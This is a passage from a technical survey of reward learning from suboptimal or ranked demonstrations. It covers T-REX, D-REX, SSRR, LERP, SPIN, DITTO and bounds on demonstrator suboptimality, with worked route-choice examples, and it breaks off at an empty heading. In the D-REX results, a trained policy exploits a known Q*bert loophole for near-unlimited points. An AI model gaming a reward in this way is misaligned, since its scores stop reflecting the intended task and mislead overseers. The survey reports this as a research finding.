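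Chen and colleagues' method next shows the judge whichever attempt would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It then asks enough questions to place that attempt in a single ordered list, which implies comparisons with all the others. With the same number of questions, this raised the average score from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task that involved crossing lava. Standard preference learning varied widely on that task, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs, because some runs learned the right goal and others the wrong one. The evidence is modest, since they describe the statistical support as not particularly strong and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. The approach also needs a judge who is still available to answer questions.

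Such errors are harder to detect with a fully offline method such as *TROFI*, which has no environment in which a trial could show that the spoon ends up behind the head. More comparisons may not fix the errors either. A later section covers a 2026 proof that reward estimates based on rankings can stay wrong.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Rankings usually require a judge, but the demonstrations sometimes come with an order of their own. If the demonstrator was practising, the later attempts are probably better. (The next section covers another way to do without a judge, which is to make worse attempts artificially.)

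Brown and colleagues tested this on their simulated robots by ranking each set of attempts by when the program made them during training, instead of by true return. T-REX again beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets, and failed again on the better set for Ant. With the best HalfCheetah demonstrations it covered 154.7, compared with 143.4 with true rankings, though the results varied a lot between runs. This is good evidence that time order can replace a judge when the demonstrator is a program whose training improves its true return.

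The order can also change what we learn from the driver. Suppose that in the first 50 mornings the driver took route A 20 times, B 20 times and C 10 times, and in the last 50 took A 40 times and B 10 times. The totals are still 60, 30 and 10. If the later mornings were better on average, then

$$0.8v_A + 0.2v_B > 0.4v_A + 0.4v_B + 0.2v_C$$

which simplifies to $v_A > \tfrac{1}{2}(v_B + v_C)$. This is evidence in favour of A, but it doesn't show that A is best. If A is worth 1, B 1.5 and C 0, the condition holds, and yet always taking A earns 0.05 less than the driver's average. A driver who has just learned to avoid C may not have settled the choice between A and B yet.

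People also don't improve steadily. They try things that fail, get tired, and sometimes practise a bad habit until it is ingrained. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, drops the assumption that each stage is better than the last. It assumes instead that the demonstrator keeps adjusting its policy in the direction that raises its return fastest, although a step that is too large can still lower the return.

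The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy at each stage by behavioural cloning, then looks for the reward weights that best explain the changes between stages. Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the count of feature 1 calls for increasing the first parameter at a rate of 2, and raising the count of feature 2 calls for increasing the second at a rate of 1. If the step size is 0.1 and the parameters rose by 0.2 and 0.3, the weights must be 1 and 3. In practice, the learner also has to estimate the step sizes.

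The experiments compared this method with T-REX on two simulated robots, with T-REX ranking the attempts by time. Both methods worked on Hopper. On Reacher, a robot arm, T-REX failed to recover a useful reward, while this method succeeded, although the policy then learned more slowly. The method tolerates some error in its assumption about how the demonstrator learns, since the demonstrator's training algorithm didn't match that assumption exactly. But it was given a short list of relevant features, such as the distance from the arm to its target, while T-REX had to learn its reward with a neural network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from modelling the learning process.

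A demonstrator who is still learning can even reveal preferences that an expert's choices would not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. Someone still learning the probabilities will press a button again if it just produced the fruit they like, so an observer who sees the fruit can infer their preference.

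In a small grid world with 25 possible rewards, they also measured what happens when the learner misjudges whether the demonstrator is still learning. When it treated a demonstrator who was still learning as one with fixed, noisy behaviour, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. Treating a fixed demonstrator as one who was still learning was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning process wrong mattered much less in most cases. The demonstrators and their learning processes were simulated. With a human demonstrator, the learner would have to decide from the log whether a change in behaviour was an improvement, a lapse or a change of mind.

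## Rankings produced by adding noise to a copied policy

A demonstrator's attempts can be hard to rank when they are all about equally good, and if the log is old, there may be nobody left to rank them. Brown and colleagues proposed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) for such cases. The learner copies the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random more and more often, and ranks the less random attempts higher. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tests, without anyone having compared the attempts.

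### From a few recordings to a ranking

D-REX has five steps.

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, the clone takes its own action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a uniformly random action with probability $\epsilon$.
3. Run the clone several times at each level and record the runs.
4. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy on top. Runs from the same level tie.
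5. Fit a reward with T-REX's ranking loss, then train a policy on that reward.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues started from 10 demonstrations and made 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. They made 40,000 ranked pairs of snippets from these 100 runs. For each simulated robot, they started from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels. D-REX can make an unlimited number of ranked runs, but it needs an environment to do so, so even its reward can't be learned offline.

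In Atari games, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and the policy sometimes remained at the start screen, accumulating reward. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this encodes some domain knowledge, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky tasks.

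### Does more noise mean worse play?

Everything depends on the assumption that the clone is better than random play and gets steadily worse as the noise rises. Brown and colleagues support it with a calculation that counts mistakes. They suppose that each state has one optimal action, that the states visited are independent of each other, and that the clone picks the optimal action with the same probability $\beta$ in every state. If there are $|A|$ actions, the noisy clone makes a mistake with probability

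$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

With four actions and $\beta = 0.7$, the clone makes a mistake on 30% of steps without noise, 52.5% at half noise and 75% when fully random. The slope of $p_\epsilon$ in $\epsilon$ is $\beta - 1/|A|$, so more noise means more mistakes whenever the clone chooses better than chance, and fewer when it chooses worse. Over a long run, the observed number of mistakes will be close to the expected number.

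Each simplification leaves out a way the ranking can be wrong. Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad, but one slip can make a robot fall while another changes nothing. Treating $\beta$ as constant excludes a clone that is right in nine states and always wrong in the tenth. Noise makes such a clone worse overall but better in the tenth state, where a random action is sometimes right.

Brown and colleagues then drop the assumption of independent states and use a standard bound on the cost of a copying error. Over $T$ steps, the noisy clone's total cost exceeds the optimal policy's by at most

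$$T^2\,\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

This limit grows with the noise, but that doesn't show that the policy actually loses more. The limit is also very loose. With 100 steps and $\beta = 0.9$, it is 1,000 even without noise, while a policy that loses at most 1 point per step can't lose more than 100.

The better support is empirical. Brown and colleagues cloned partly trained programs on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, then measured the true return at each noise level. As noise increased, the return fell almost steadily to the level of random play. But they had used the true reward to choose demonstrators that performed well above random play.

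If the demonstrator makes a systematic error, the ranking can be exactly backwards. The worker who goes to the office every day out of habit earns 1 point a day, although a day at home is worth 3. A clone that chooses at random half the time stays home on a quarter of days and earns 1.5 points a day, and a fully random clone earns 2. D-REX ranks the noiseless clone first, so it learns a reward that favors the office, and a policy optimized for that reward goes there every day.

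### Where the information comes from

The clone of the driver with three routes takes A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of mornings, and the fully random clone takes each on a third of mornings. D-REX pairs a noiseless morning with a random one and labels the noiseless one better. In these pairs, A ranks above B twice as often as B ranks above A, because the noiseless clone takes A twice as often as B. Minimizing the ranking loss therefore gives A a reward $\ln 2$ higher than B's and, by the same reasoning, $\ln 6$ higher than C's.

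These are the differences between $\ln 0.6$, $\ln 0.3$ and $\ln 0.1$, the rewards the Boltzmann model inferred from the same log. The learner always takes A and predicts the same gain of 0.387. So in a one-off decision, adding noise provides no new information about the routes. The inferred values come from the driver's choice frequencies and the assumption that noise is harmful.

That assumption can be true and the learner can still lose. The claim that the driver beats random play amounts to

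$$8v_A > v_B + 7v_C$$

Suppose A is worth 1, B 3 and C 0. The driver averages 1.5 and random play averages 1.33, so every ranking by noise level is correct. The learner still takes A every day and earns 1, half a point less than the driver.

Noise contributes more in longer tasks, because running the noisy clone shows what random actions lead to. For example, a robot that acts at random falls over, and the recordings of the fall are new data. Brown and colleagues suggest this resembles watching a demonstrator in several environments with different dynamics. However, a person slows down on an icy road, and that adjustment reveals what they care about. The clone doesn't adjust to the noise, so its runs contain less information than a real demonstrator's would.

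### A habit that a correct ranking rewards

Brown and colleagues explain D-REX by how noise changes the frequency of features. Those that become rarer with noise are probably good, those that become more common are probably bad, and those that don't change probably don't matter. This reasoning fails when the demonstrator does something bad more often than a random player, because noise makes that behavior rarer, so the method would probably treat it as good.

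Suppose a one-step task has two features, progress and a bad habit, and the true reward is progress minus half the habit. The clone averages 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on the habit, and random play averages 0.1 on both. At noise level $\epsilon$, the feature averages are

$$(1-\epsilon)\,(0.6,\ 0.4) + \epsilon\,(0.1,\ 0.1)$$

The true return is 0.4 for the clone and 0.05 for random play, and it falls steadily in between, so every ranking is right. The difference between any two levels is some positive multiple of (0.5, 0.3), so the ranking of the levels implies only one constraint on the weights, however many levels there are:

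$$w \cdot (0.5,\ 0.3) > 0$$

The true weights (1, −0.5) satisfy it, but so do the weights (1, 0.6), which reward the habit. A learner that starts with both weights at zero and fits them to the average features by gradient descent will arrive at the wrong weights, up to scale, because each update moves them along (0.5, 0.3), the same direction as (1, 0.6).

Suppose two new policies are available, one at (0.6, 1.0) and the other at (0.9, 0). Under the weights (1, 0.6) they score 1.2 and 0.9, so the learner picks the first, which has more of the habit. The learner predicts a gain of 0.36 over the clone's 0.84, but the true return falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The second policy would have raised the true return to 0.9.

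In sequential tasks the constraints differ, because noise affects some features more than others. Suppose progress now takes two deliberate actions in a row, while the habit takes only one. At half noise, the extra progress over random play falls to a quarter and the extra habit falls to a half, so the features are (0.225, 0.25). Comparing the clone with half noise gives the constraint $w \cdot (0.375, 0.15) > 0$, and comparing half noise with random play gives $w \cdot (0.125, 0.15) > 0$. If the weight on progress is 1, the weight on the habit must now be above −0.83, compared with −1.67 before.

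This constraint is tighter, but it is on the wrong side, so +0.6 still fits. As long as every increase in noise reduces both features, any two positive weights will fit the ranking. The learner would need a comparison in which noise makes the habit more common. For example, if a little noise lowered progress to 0.5 and raised the habit to 0.8, the weight on the habit would have to be below 0.25, and the policy at (0.9, 0) would win under every remaining pair of weights.

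D-REX can therefore learn that collisions are bad, because random steering causes more of them. It has much more difficulty with mistakes that take some skill, such as the delivery driver's minimizing distance instead of time. Random turns make a trip longer in both kilometres and minutes, so ranking the trips by noise can't show which one matters.

### How well D-REX performed

The table gives true returns. As with T-REX, Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs, judged by the true return. The last column gives the returns of the survival policy from the previous section, which they trained only on the Atari games.

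| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | GAIL | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 30 | 95 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
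| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, where the demonstrator usually won but the learned policy usually lost. The clone alone did better than the average demonstration on Pong, so the failure came from the learned reward or the attempt to optimize it. On Q*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its high score is weak evidence that the learner understood what the demonstrator was trying to do.

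Brown and colleagues squash the learned reward so that it is never negative, which by itself rewards the policy for staying alive. They ran the survival policy because they were worried about this side effect. Survival alone beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Only the Atari results on Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders need another explanation, and D-REX's lead over the best demonstration was fairly small on the last two.

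The Hopper result is a reason not to read too much into a win. GAIL scored 2,700, more than D-REX and more than twice the best demonstration, although it aims only to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator. If it had fully succeeded, it would have matched the demonstrator's score. One possible explanation is that the usual version of GAIL never gives a negative reward, and a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the method may have rewarded the robot for staying upright. Whatever the cause, the method didn't predict the gain, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments GAIL scored well below the Hopper demonstrations. D-REX's Hopper scores also varied widely, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574.

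In a later independent test, *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) ran D-REX on twelve tasks and averaged over nine trials instead of taking the best of three runs. D-REX beat the clone on ten tasks, often by a wide margin, but it scored 395 on Ant against the clone's 697, and −20.6 on Pong, about the same as random play. This is good evidence that noise rankings often help when the demonstrator is a partly trained program. People's mistakes are more likely to be habits, though, and neither group tested D-REX on human demonstrations.

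### Using the size of the drop

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. That order is the same whether performance holds up until half the actions are random and then collapses, or declines evenly from the start. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this makes the ranking approach unreliable. Their method, SSRR, tries to estimate how far performance falls at each noise level.

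It begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose classifier contains an explicit reward. AIRL produces both an initial reward and an initial policy from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the initial reward, and fits a smooth S-shaped curve $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores, where $\eta$ is the noise level. It then trains a new reward so that the total over each run matches the curve:

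$$\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t) \approx \sigma(\eta)$$

The size of the drop can be much more informative than the order. In the one-step habit example, suppose the learner were given the true returns, 0.4 for the clone and 0.05 for random play. It would then have two equations, $0.6w_1 + 0.4w_2 = 0.4$ and $0.1w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 0.05$, whose only solution is the true reward, $w = (1, -0.5)$.

But SSRR doesn't have access to the true returns. If the initial reward has the weights (1, 0.6), it gives the clone 0.84 and random play 0.16, and solving the equations with these numbers gives (1, 0.6) again. The curve can smooth out random errors in the initial reward, as intended, but it doesn't remove a consistent error. And the initial reward comes from a method that favors rewards under which the demonstrator scores well, so it is likely to reward the demonstrator's habits.

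In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raise two problems with noise. Noise matters only in some states, since random actions do little harm while a robot is standing idle. Some policies are also worse than random. A random policy leaves HalfCheetah roughly where it started, but a policy that runs backwards earns less reward, and no amount of noise would reliably produce that policy.

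They therefore made worse policies in other ways, by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a heavier penalty on large network weights. They compared the results with SSRR on two robots. For each method, they optimized the learned reward that had correlated best with the true return, a choice that requires access to the true reward.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 803 | 1,298 |
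| Best demonstration | 1,246 | 1,559 |
| SSRR (noise) | 2,853 | 3,944 |
| Fewer demonstrations | 573 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 4,968 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 8,022 | 952 |

The method using the weight penalty earned more than six times as much as the best demonstration on HalfCheetah, but less than the average demonstration on Ant. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay found that the ranking was poor partly because the policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted at random. The method had labelled the penalty of 100 as the worst, so part of its ranking was backwards. Adding noise at least moves a policy towards random play, whereas changing the training procedure can have almost any effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. The designer therefore has to choose one,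 and the obvious way to check the choice is against the true return.

Huo and colleagues keep D-REX's rankings but weight them by the size of the noise gap. They assume the demonstrator maximizes a personal estimate of the reward, equal to the true reward plus a random error drawn anew at each choice. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the demonstrator's choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Their theory therefore leaves room for improvement on the demonstrator for the same reason the Boltzmann model does. It doesn't cover errors that persist across choices, such as those of a person who overrates the same route every morning.

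From this model they derive an upper bound on how much the return can differ between two noise levels $\eta_i > \eta_j$. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln \eta_i - \ln \eta_j}$, and their method, LERP, divides the difference in fitted return by this square root before applying the ranking loss. The square root is 0.83 for noise levels of 5% and 10%, and 0.23 for 90% and 95%. LERP therefore assumes that added noise reduces return most when the policy has little noise to begin with, which is plausible for a robot that can fall over. As in the D-REX proof, an upper bound on the difference doesn't establish that the noisier policy is worse.

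LERP beat the best demonstration on nine of the twelve tasks and had the highest average among the imitation methods on ten. On Ant it scored 613, which was still below the clone's score.

Huo and colleagues also tested extrapolation directly by checking whether the learned rewards could rank runs from a program better than the demonstrator. A correlation of 1 means the reward tracks the true return perfectly, and −1 means it reverses it. On Hopper, the rewards learned by D-REX and LERP both had a correlation of 0.99 on the noisy runs, but −0.91 and −0.62 respectively on the better runs. The policies trained on these rewards still scored 1,541 and 2,809, compared with 973 for the clone.

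On Ant the pattern was the opposite. Both rewards ordered the better runs very well, at 0.95 and 0.96, but both policies did worse than the clone. So a gain in true return is weak evidence that the reward extrapolated correctly, and correct extrapolation on recorded runs doesn't guarantee a gain. The Hopper rewards may have been good enough to teach the robot to stay up and move forward, but wrong about what distinguishes a good run from an excellent one.

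Later methods learn the reward differently. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) builds on this line of work and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, to try to make the reward generalize better. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) uses no noise. It learns from unlabelled video to predict how far a task has progressed, and rewards a robot for that progress. It also needs no judge, but if the people in the videos routinely take a detour, it may reward the detour as progress.

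### Ranking demonstrations above a model's own outputs

A language model is a policy because it produces text by choosing one token at a time, and supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach it from examples, is behavioural cloning. Two methods from 2024 go further by treating the model's own answers as worse than the demonstrations, instead of adding noise to produce worse attempts.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SPIN, which starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts with reference answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the next version learns to prefer the reference answer to the model's answer. The new version then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

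They prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. For example, suppose a model that picks routes has already matched the driver's 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. In pairs of one driver's choice and one model's choice, the driver's A beats the model's B as often as the driver's B beats the model's A, so training no longer changes the model. If the model shifts to 80% A, 15% B and 5% C, the driver's B beats the model's A in 24% of pairs, while the driver's A beats the model's B in only 9%. Training then pushes the model back towards B.

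D-REX doesn't have this limit. Its noisy runs stay the same while the policy improves, so a reward that favours A still favours A after the learner has outperformed the driver. SPIN's comparisons change with the model and always rank the demonstrations above the model's own outputs, so any improvement on the demonstrator counts as an error.

SPIN can still improve a model a great deal, because the model starts out worse than the reference answers. Its average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over successive rounds, while more supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data left scores flat or lowered them. This shows that training on comparisons can get more out of demonstrations than plain copying does. It doesn't show that the model beat whoever wrote the demonstrations, and the theory gives no reason to expect that.

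Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, claim that their method, DITTO, can outperform the demonstrator. DITTO adapts a model to one person's writing using fewer than ten examples. It ranks the person's texts above everything the model writes, and later versions of the model above earlier ones. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons pair the person's text with the current model's, 20% pair it with an older version's, and 10% compare two versions of the model. The ranking of versions assumes that the model improves in each round, which Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee but generally observed.

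Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, so the ranking of the person's text depends on the optimality assumption. Their lemma still gives a condition under which DITTO is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations.

To see what the condition requires, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty for departing from it, and $\pi^*$ the best policy under that penalty, with penalized score $J^*$. Write KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]$ for its expected reward, and $\mathbb{E}_D[r]$ for the average reward of the demonstrations. The lemma requires

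$$J^* - \mathbb{E}_D[r] \;>\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The earlier derivation for penalized policies showed that any policy's penalized score falls short of the best by $\lambda$ times its divergence from the best policy. For the trained model, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = J^* - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

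Using this equation to replace $J^*$ in the condition cancels both divergences and leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_D[r]$. The condition therefore just restates that the model beats the demonstrations, so the lemma is true but gives no independent reason to expect a gain. If the person is optimal, the condition can hold only when the few recorded texts happen to fall below the person's usual standard.

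A model could improve on a person who isn't optimal, but DITTO's ranking gives it little help in doing so. Nine in ten comparisons rank the person's text above the model's, regardless of what the model wrote. The comparisons with the current model restrain it, as they do in SPIN. But if the person does something much more often than the early model did, the comparisons with older versions can push the current model to do it even more often than the person does. This can happen whether the habit is a strength or a mannerism, because the ranking does not distinguish between the two.

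In tests by Shaikh and colleagues, DITTO beat supervised fine-tuning by 11 percentage points on average in head-to-head win rates on author-specific writing, and by 12 points in a study where 16 people supplied demonstrations by editing emails. This is good evidence that a few examples, ranked this way, teach a model someone's style better than copying alone. The tests compared DITTO with other ways of adapting a model, so they don't show whether it writes better than the person it learned from.

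## Stating how far from optimal each demonstrator may be

A designer may have no ranking and no theory of the demonstrator's mistakes, but still be willing to put a limit on how much the mistakes cost. The learner then assumes that the demonstrator is at most $\varepsilon$ short of optimal and keeps every reward $R$ that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J(\pi \mid R) - J(\pi_D \mid R) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

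The left side is the predicted gain under $R$, so the learner can predict a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ whichever of these rewards it picks. The designer fixes this limit in advance by choosing $\varepsilon$, and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ brings back the circular argument.

For the worker who goes to the office out of habit, a bound of 18 points or more puts the true reward back in the set of possible rewards. But the set still contains a reward of 3 for the office and 1 for home, under which the worker is optimal. The bound therefore allows that the worker could do better but gives no reason to think so.

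### Upper limits and lower limits

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, let the designer state a range $[L, U]$ for how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. The case above has $L = 0$. If $L$ is positive, every reward in the set predicts a gain of at least $L$, because the designer has said that the demonstrator makes mistakes.

Knowing how far the demonstrator is from optimal still may not tell the learner what to do instead. In their example, a diner chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Suppose we know that the muffin is exactly 0.01 short of the best choice. One reward that fits gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. A learner that switches to cake gains 0.01 under the first reward and loses 0.99 under the second. The learner can't tell from the diner's choice how cake compares with soup.

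Upper limits are even weaker than they look. With the normalized rewards of Kim and colleagues, no shortfall can exceed 1. Take any reward $R$ and mix it with the flat reward $R_0$, under which all policies tie:

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R$$

$R_t$ ranks all policies as $R$ does, but every shortfall shrinks by the factor $t$. If $t$ is no larger than the smallest declared bound, $R_t$ satisfies every bound. So if all the bounds are positive, the rewards that satisfy them include a scaled-down copy of every possible reward, even the opposite of the true one. The bounds restrict only how large a shortfall a reward can assign to the demonstrators.

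A positive lower limit on how far a demonstrator is from optimal rules out the copies of a reward that are scaled closest to zero. So does a statement that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin. Kim and colleagues show that such margins add up. If the first demonstrator beats the second by at least 0.1 and the second beats the third by at least 0.05, then the best policy must beat the worst by at least 0.15 under every remaining reward.

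### One optimal expert and some lesser ones

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) supplements an optimal expert with sub-optimal ones, using declared bounds on how far they fall short. Its example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and beginners. The learner keeps the rewards under which the professional is optimal and every other driver falls short of the professional by at most a known amount $\xi$.

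Suppose the professional, who is optimal, always takes road A, and a second driver, who is at most 0.1 short of optimal, always takes road B. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the professional's choice alone allows B to be worse than A by up to 1. The second driver's choice lowers that limit to 0.1. If A then closes, the learner can take B knowing that it is at most 0.1 worse than any other road, since no road is better than A. The learner has no such guarantee for road C, which neither driver takes.

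The second driver adds no information if he drives exactly like the professional, or if $\xi$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could lose. His bound is also looser for actions he rarely takes. In a one-off decision, if $\xi$ is 0.02 and he takes B 10% of the time, B could be worse than A by as much as 0.2. Poiani and colleagues also find that erratic lesser experts can greatly increase the number of samples the learner needs.

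None of this helps a learner beat the best demonstrator, because the method assumes the professional is optimal. A learner can beat the second driver by copying the professional, without inferring a reward.

### Specialists, none of them optimal

Kim and colleagues do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far it falls short of optimal, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. The true reward stays in it as long as each demonstrator's true shortfall is within its declared bound.

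This approach suits demonstrators who are good at different things. Suppose a delivery trip passes two junctions, each with a shortcut that adds 4 points to the true reward. Driver 1 knows only the first shortcut and driver 2 knows only the second. Each driver is therefore 4 points short of a driver who takes both, and the designer declares a bound of 4 for each. A learner that combined their knowledge would beat them both.

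The inferred values of the shortcuts, relative to the ordinary roads, are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Driver 2 skips the first shortcut, so his bound implies $x_1 \le 4$, and driver 1's bound implies $x_2 \le 4$. The bounds allow $x_1 = x_2 = 4$, but they also allow $x_1 = x_2 = -4$, under which both shortcuts are bad and each driver loses 4 points by taking one. Both rewards would still fit even if the designer knew that each driver was exactly 4 points short of optimal.

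A cautious learner could choose the policy whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most methods instead optimize an arbitrary reward from the set, with no guarantee about the loss under the true one. With the two junctions, every policy loses at least 4 points under one of the two opposite rewards. Copying either driver never loses more than 4, so the cautious learner has no reason to do anything else.

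If someone who takes neither shortcut does worse than each of the drivers, both shortcuts must be good. Provided that the shortcuts' values add together, taking both is then the best policy under every remaining reward, and the learner can justify a claim to beat both drivers.

### Two guarantees about the reward set

Kim and colleagues ask how far the learner's set, $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$, can be from the set of rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. Let $d^*$ be the optimal policy's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1, and let $d_k$ be demonstrator $k$'s. Under a reward $R$, a policy with occupancy $d$ has return $R \cdot d$ and shortfall $S(R, d)$.

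Their first theorem needs data that are close to optimal:

$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} S(R, d^*) \;\le\; \min_{(d,\,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \|d - d^*\|_1 + \varepsilon \big\}$$

The minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators, with their bounds averaged in the same proportions. The distance $\|d - d^*\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in time spent on each state-action pair. For example, if a careful driver takes the better of two roads on 99% of mornings and has a declared bound of 0.01, the distance is 0.02 and the right side is 0.03.

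The second theorem does not need anyone near the optimum. Suppose that for every reward $\tilde R$ under which the optimal policy is more than $\delta$ short, there is a reward $R'$ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator $k$, such that

$$(\tilde R - R') \cdot (d^* - d_k) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_k - \delta \le S(R', d_k) \le \varepsilon_k$$

Then, under every reward in the set, the optimal policy is at most $\delta$ short of the best policy for that reward. Together, the two conditions mean that the optimal policy beats demonstrator $k$ by more than $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ under $\tilde R$. The optimal policy is more than $\delta$ short of the best policy under $\tilde R$, so demonstrator $k$ is more than $\varepsilon_k$ short and the learner rejects $\tilde R$.

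Suppose a reward in the junction example gives the first shortcut 2 points and the second −3. Driver 2 skips the first and takes the second, so he falls 5 points short of optimal under that reward. His bound is 4, so the reward is ruled out. The reward that gives both shortcuts −4 is not ruled out, because under it the truly optimal policy scores worse than both drivers. So it isn't enough for the specialists to cover everything between them. For every badly wrong reward, there must also be a demonstrator whose mistakes still lose many points under that reward. A designer can't check this without knowing the optimal policy.

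Both theorems limit how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, not how much the learned policy loses under the true one. The two can differ greatly, as the careful driver's case shows. A reward of 0.495 for the better road and 0.505 for the worse one fits her bound, and under it the truly optimal policy is 0.01 short, well within the theorem's limit. A learner that optimizes this reward takes the worse road every morning. If the true reward is 1 for the better road and 0 for the other, the learner earns nothing while the careful driver earns 0.99.

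### Where maximum entropy and rankings can fail

Kim and colleagues also prove that two other estimators can have a large error even when the bound in their first theorem is arbitrarily small. One is a maximum-entropy estimator that fixes each demonstrator's temperature in advance.

For that estimator, they add many poor demonstrators to one good one. Suppose two careless drivers, who always take the worse road, join the careful driver, and the designer truthfully declares that they may be up to 1 short of optimal. A bound of 1 excludes nothing, so the careless drivers don't affect the feasible set, but they do affect the maximum-entropy estimate. The pooled log shows the worse road on 67% of mornings, so with a temperature of 1 for everybody, the estimator rates that road 0.71 higher than the better one. This result doesn't apply to Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates each demonstrator's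 precision from the data.

The feasible set avoids the large error, but the learner may still choose the wrong road. Kim and colleagues suggest picking the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy, and using a uniformly random policy when there is no natural baseline. Here the average demonstrator takes the worse road more often than the random policy does. The learner therefore rates the worse road as highly as the careful driver's bound allows, about 0.01 above the better one, and takes it every day. Kim and colleagues require the baseline to be worse than the demonstrators, and the random policy isn't, but the learner can't tell that from the log.

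The second estimator uses rankings, like T-REX. The example has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two take it 5% of the time and the second action otherwise, and the last always takes the third action. The learner receives only rankings that place each of the first three above the last. The rewards must sum to 1, so giving more to the second action leaves less for the best one. In two of the three comparisons, the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly takes the second action, so the estimator assigns that action the entire reward.

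This is a fair warning about incomplete rankings, but the comparison is uneven. The feasible-set method succeeds on this example because the designer declares the first demonstrator optimal, with a bound of 0. The ranking learner's data don't include the fact that the first demonstrator beats the middle two. If they did, the same estimator would give all the reward to the best action.

### The grid world and the tool-use task

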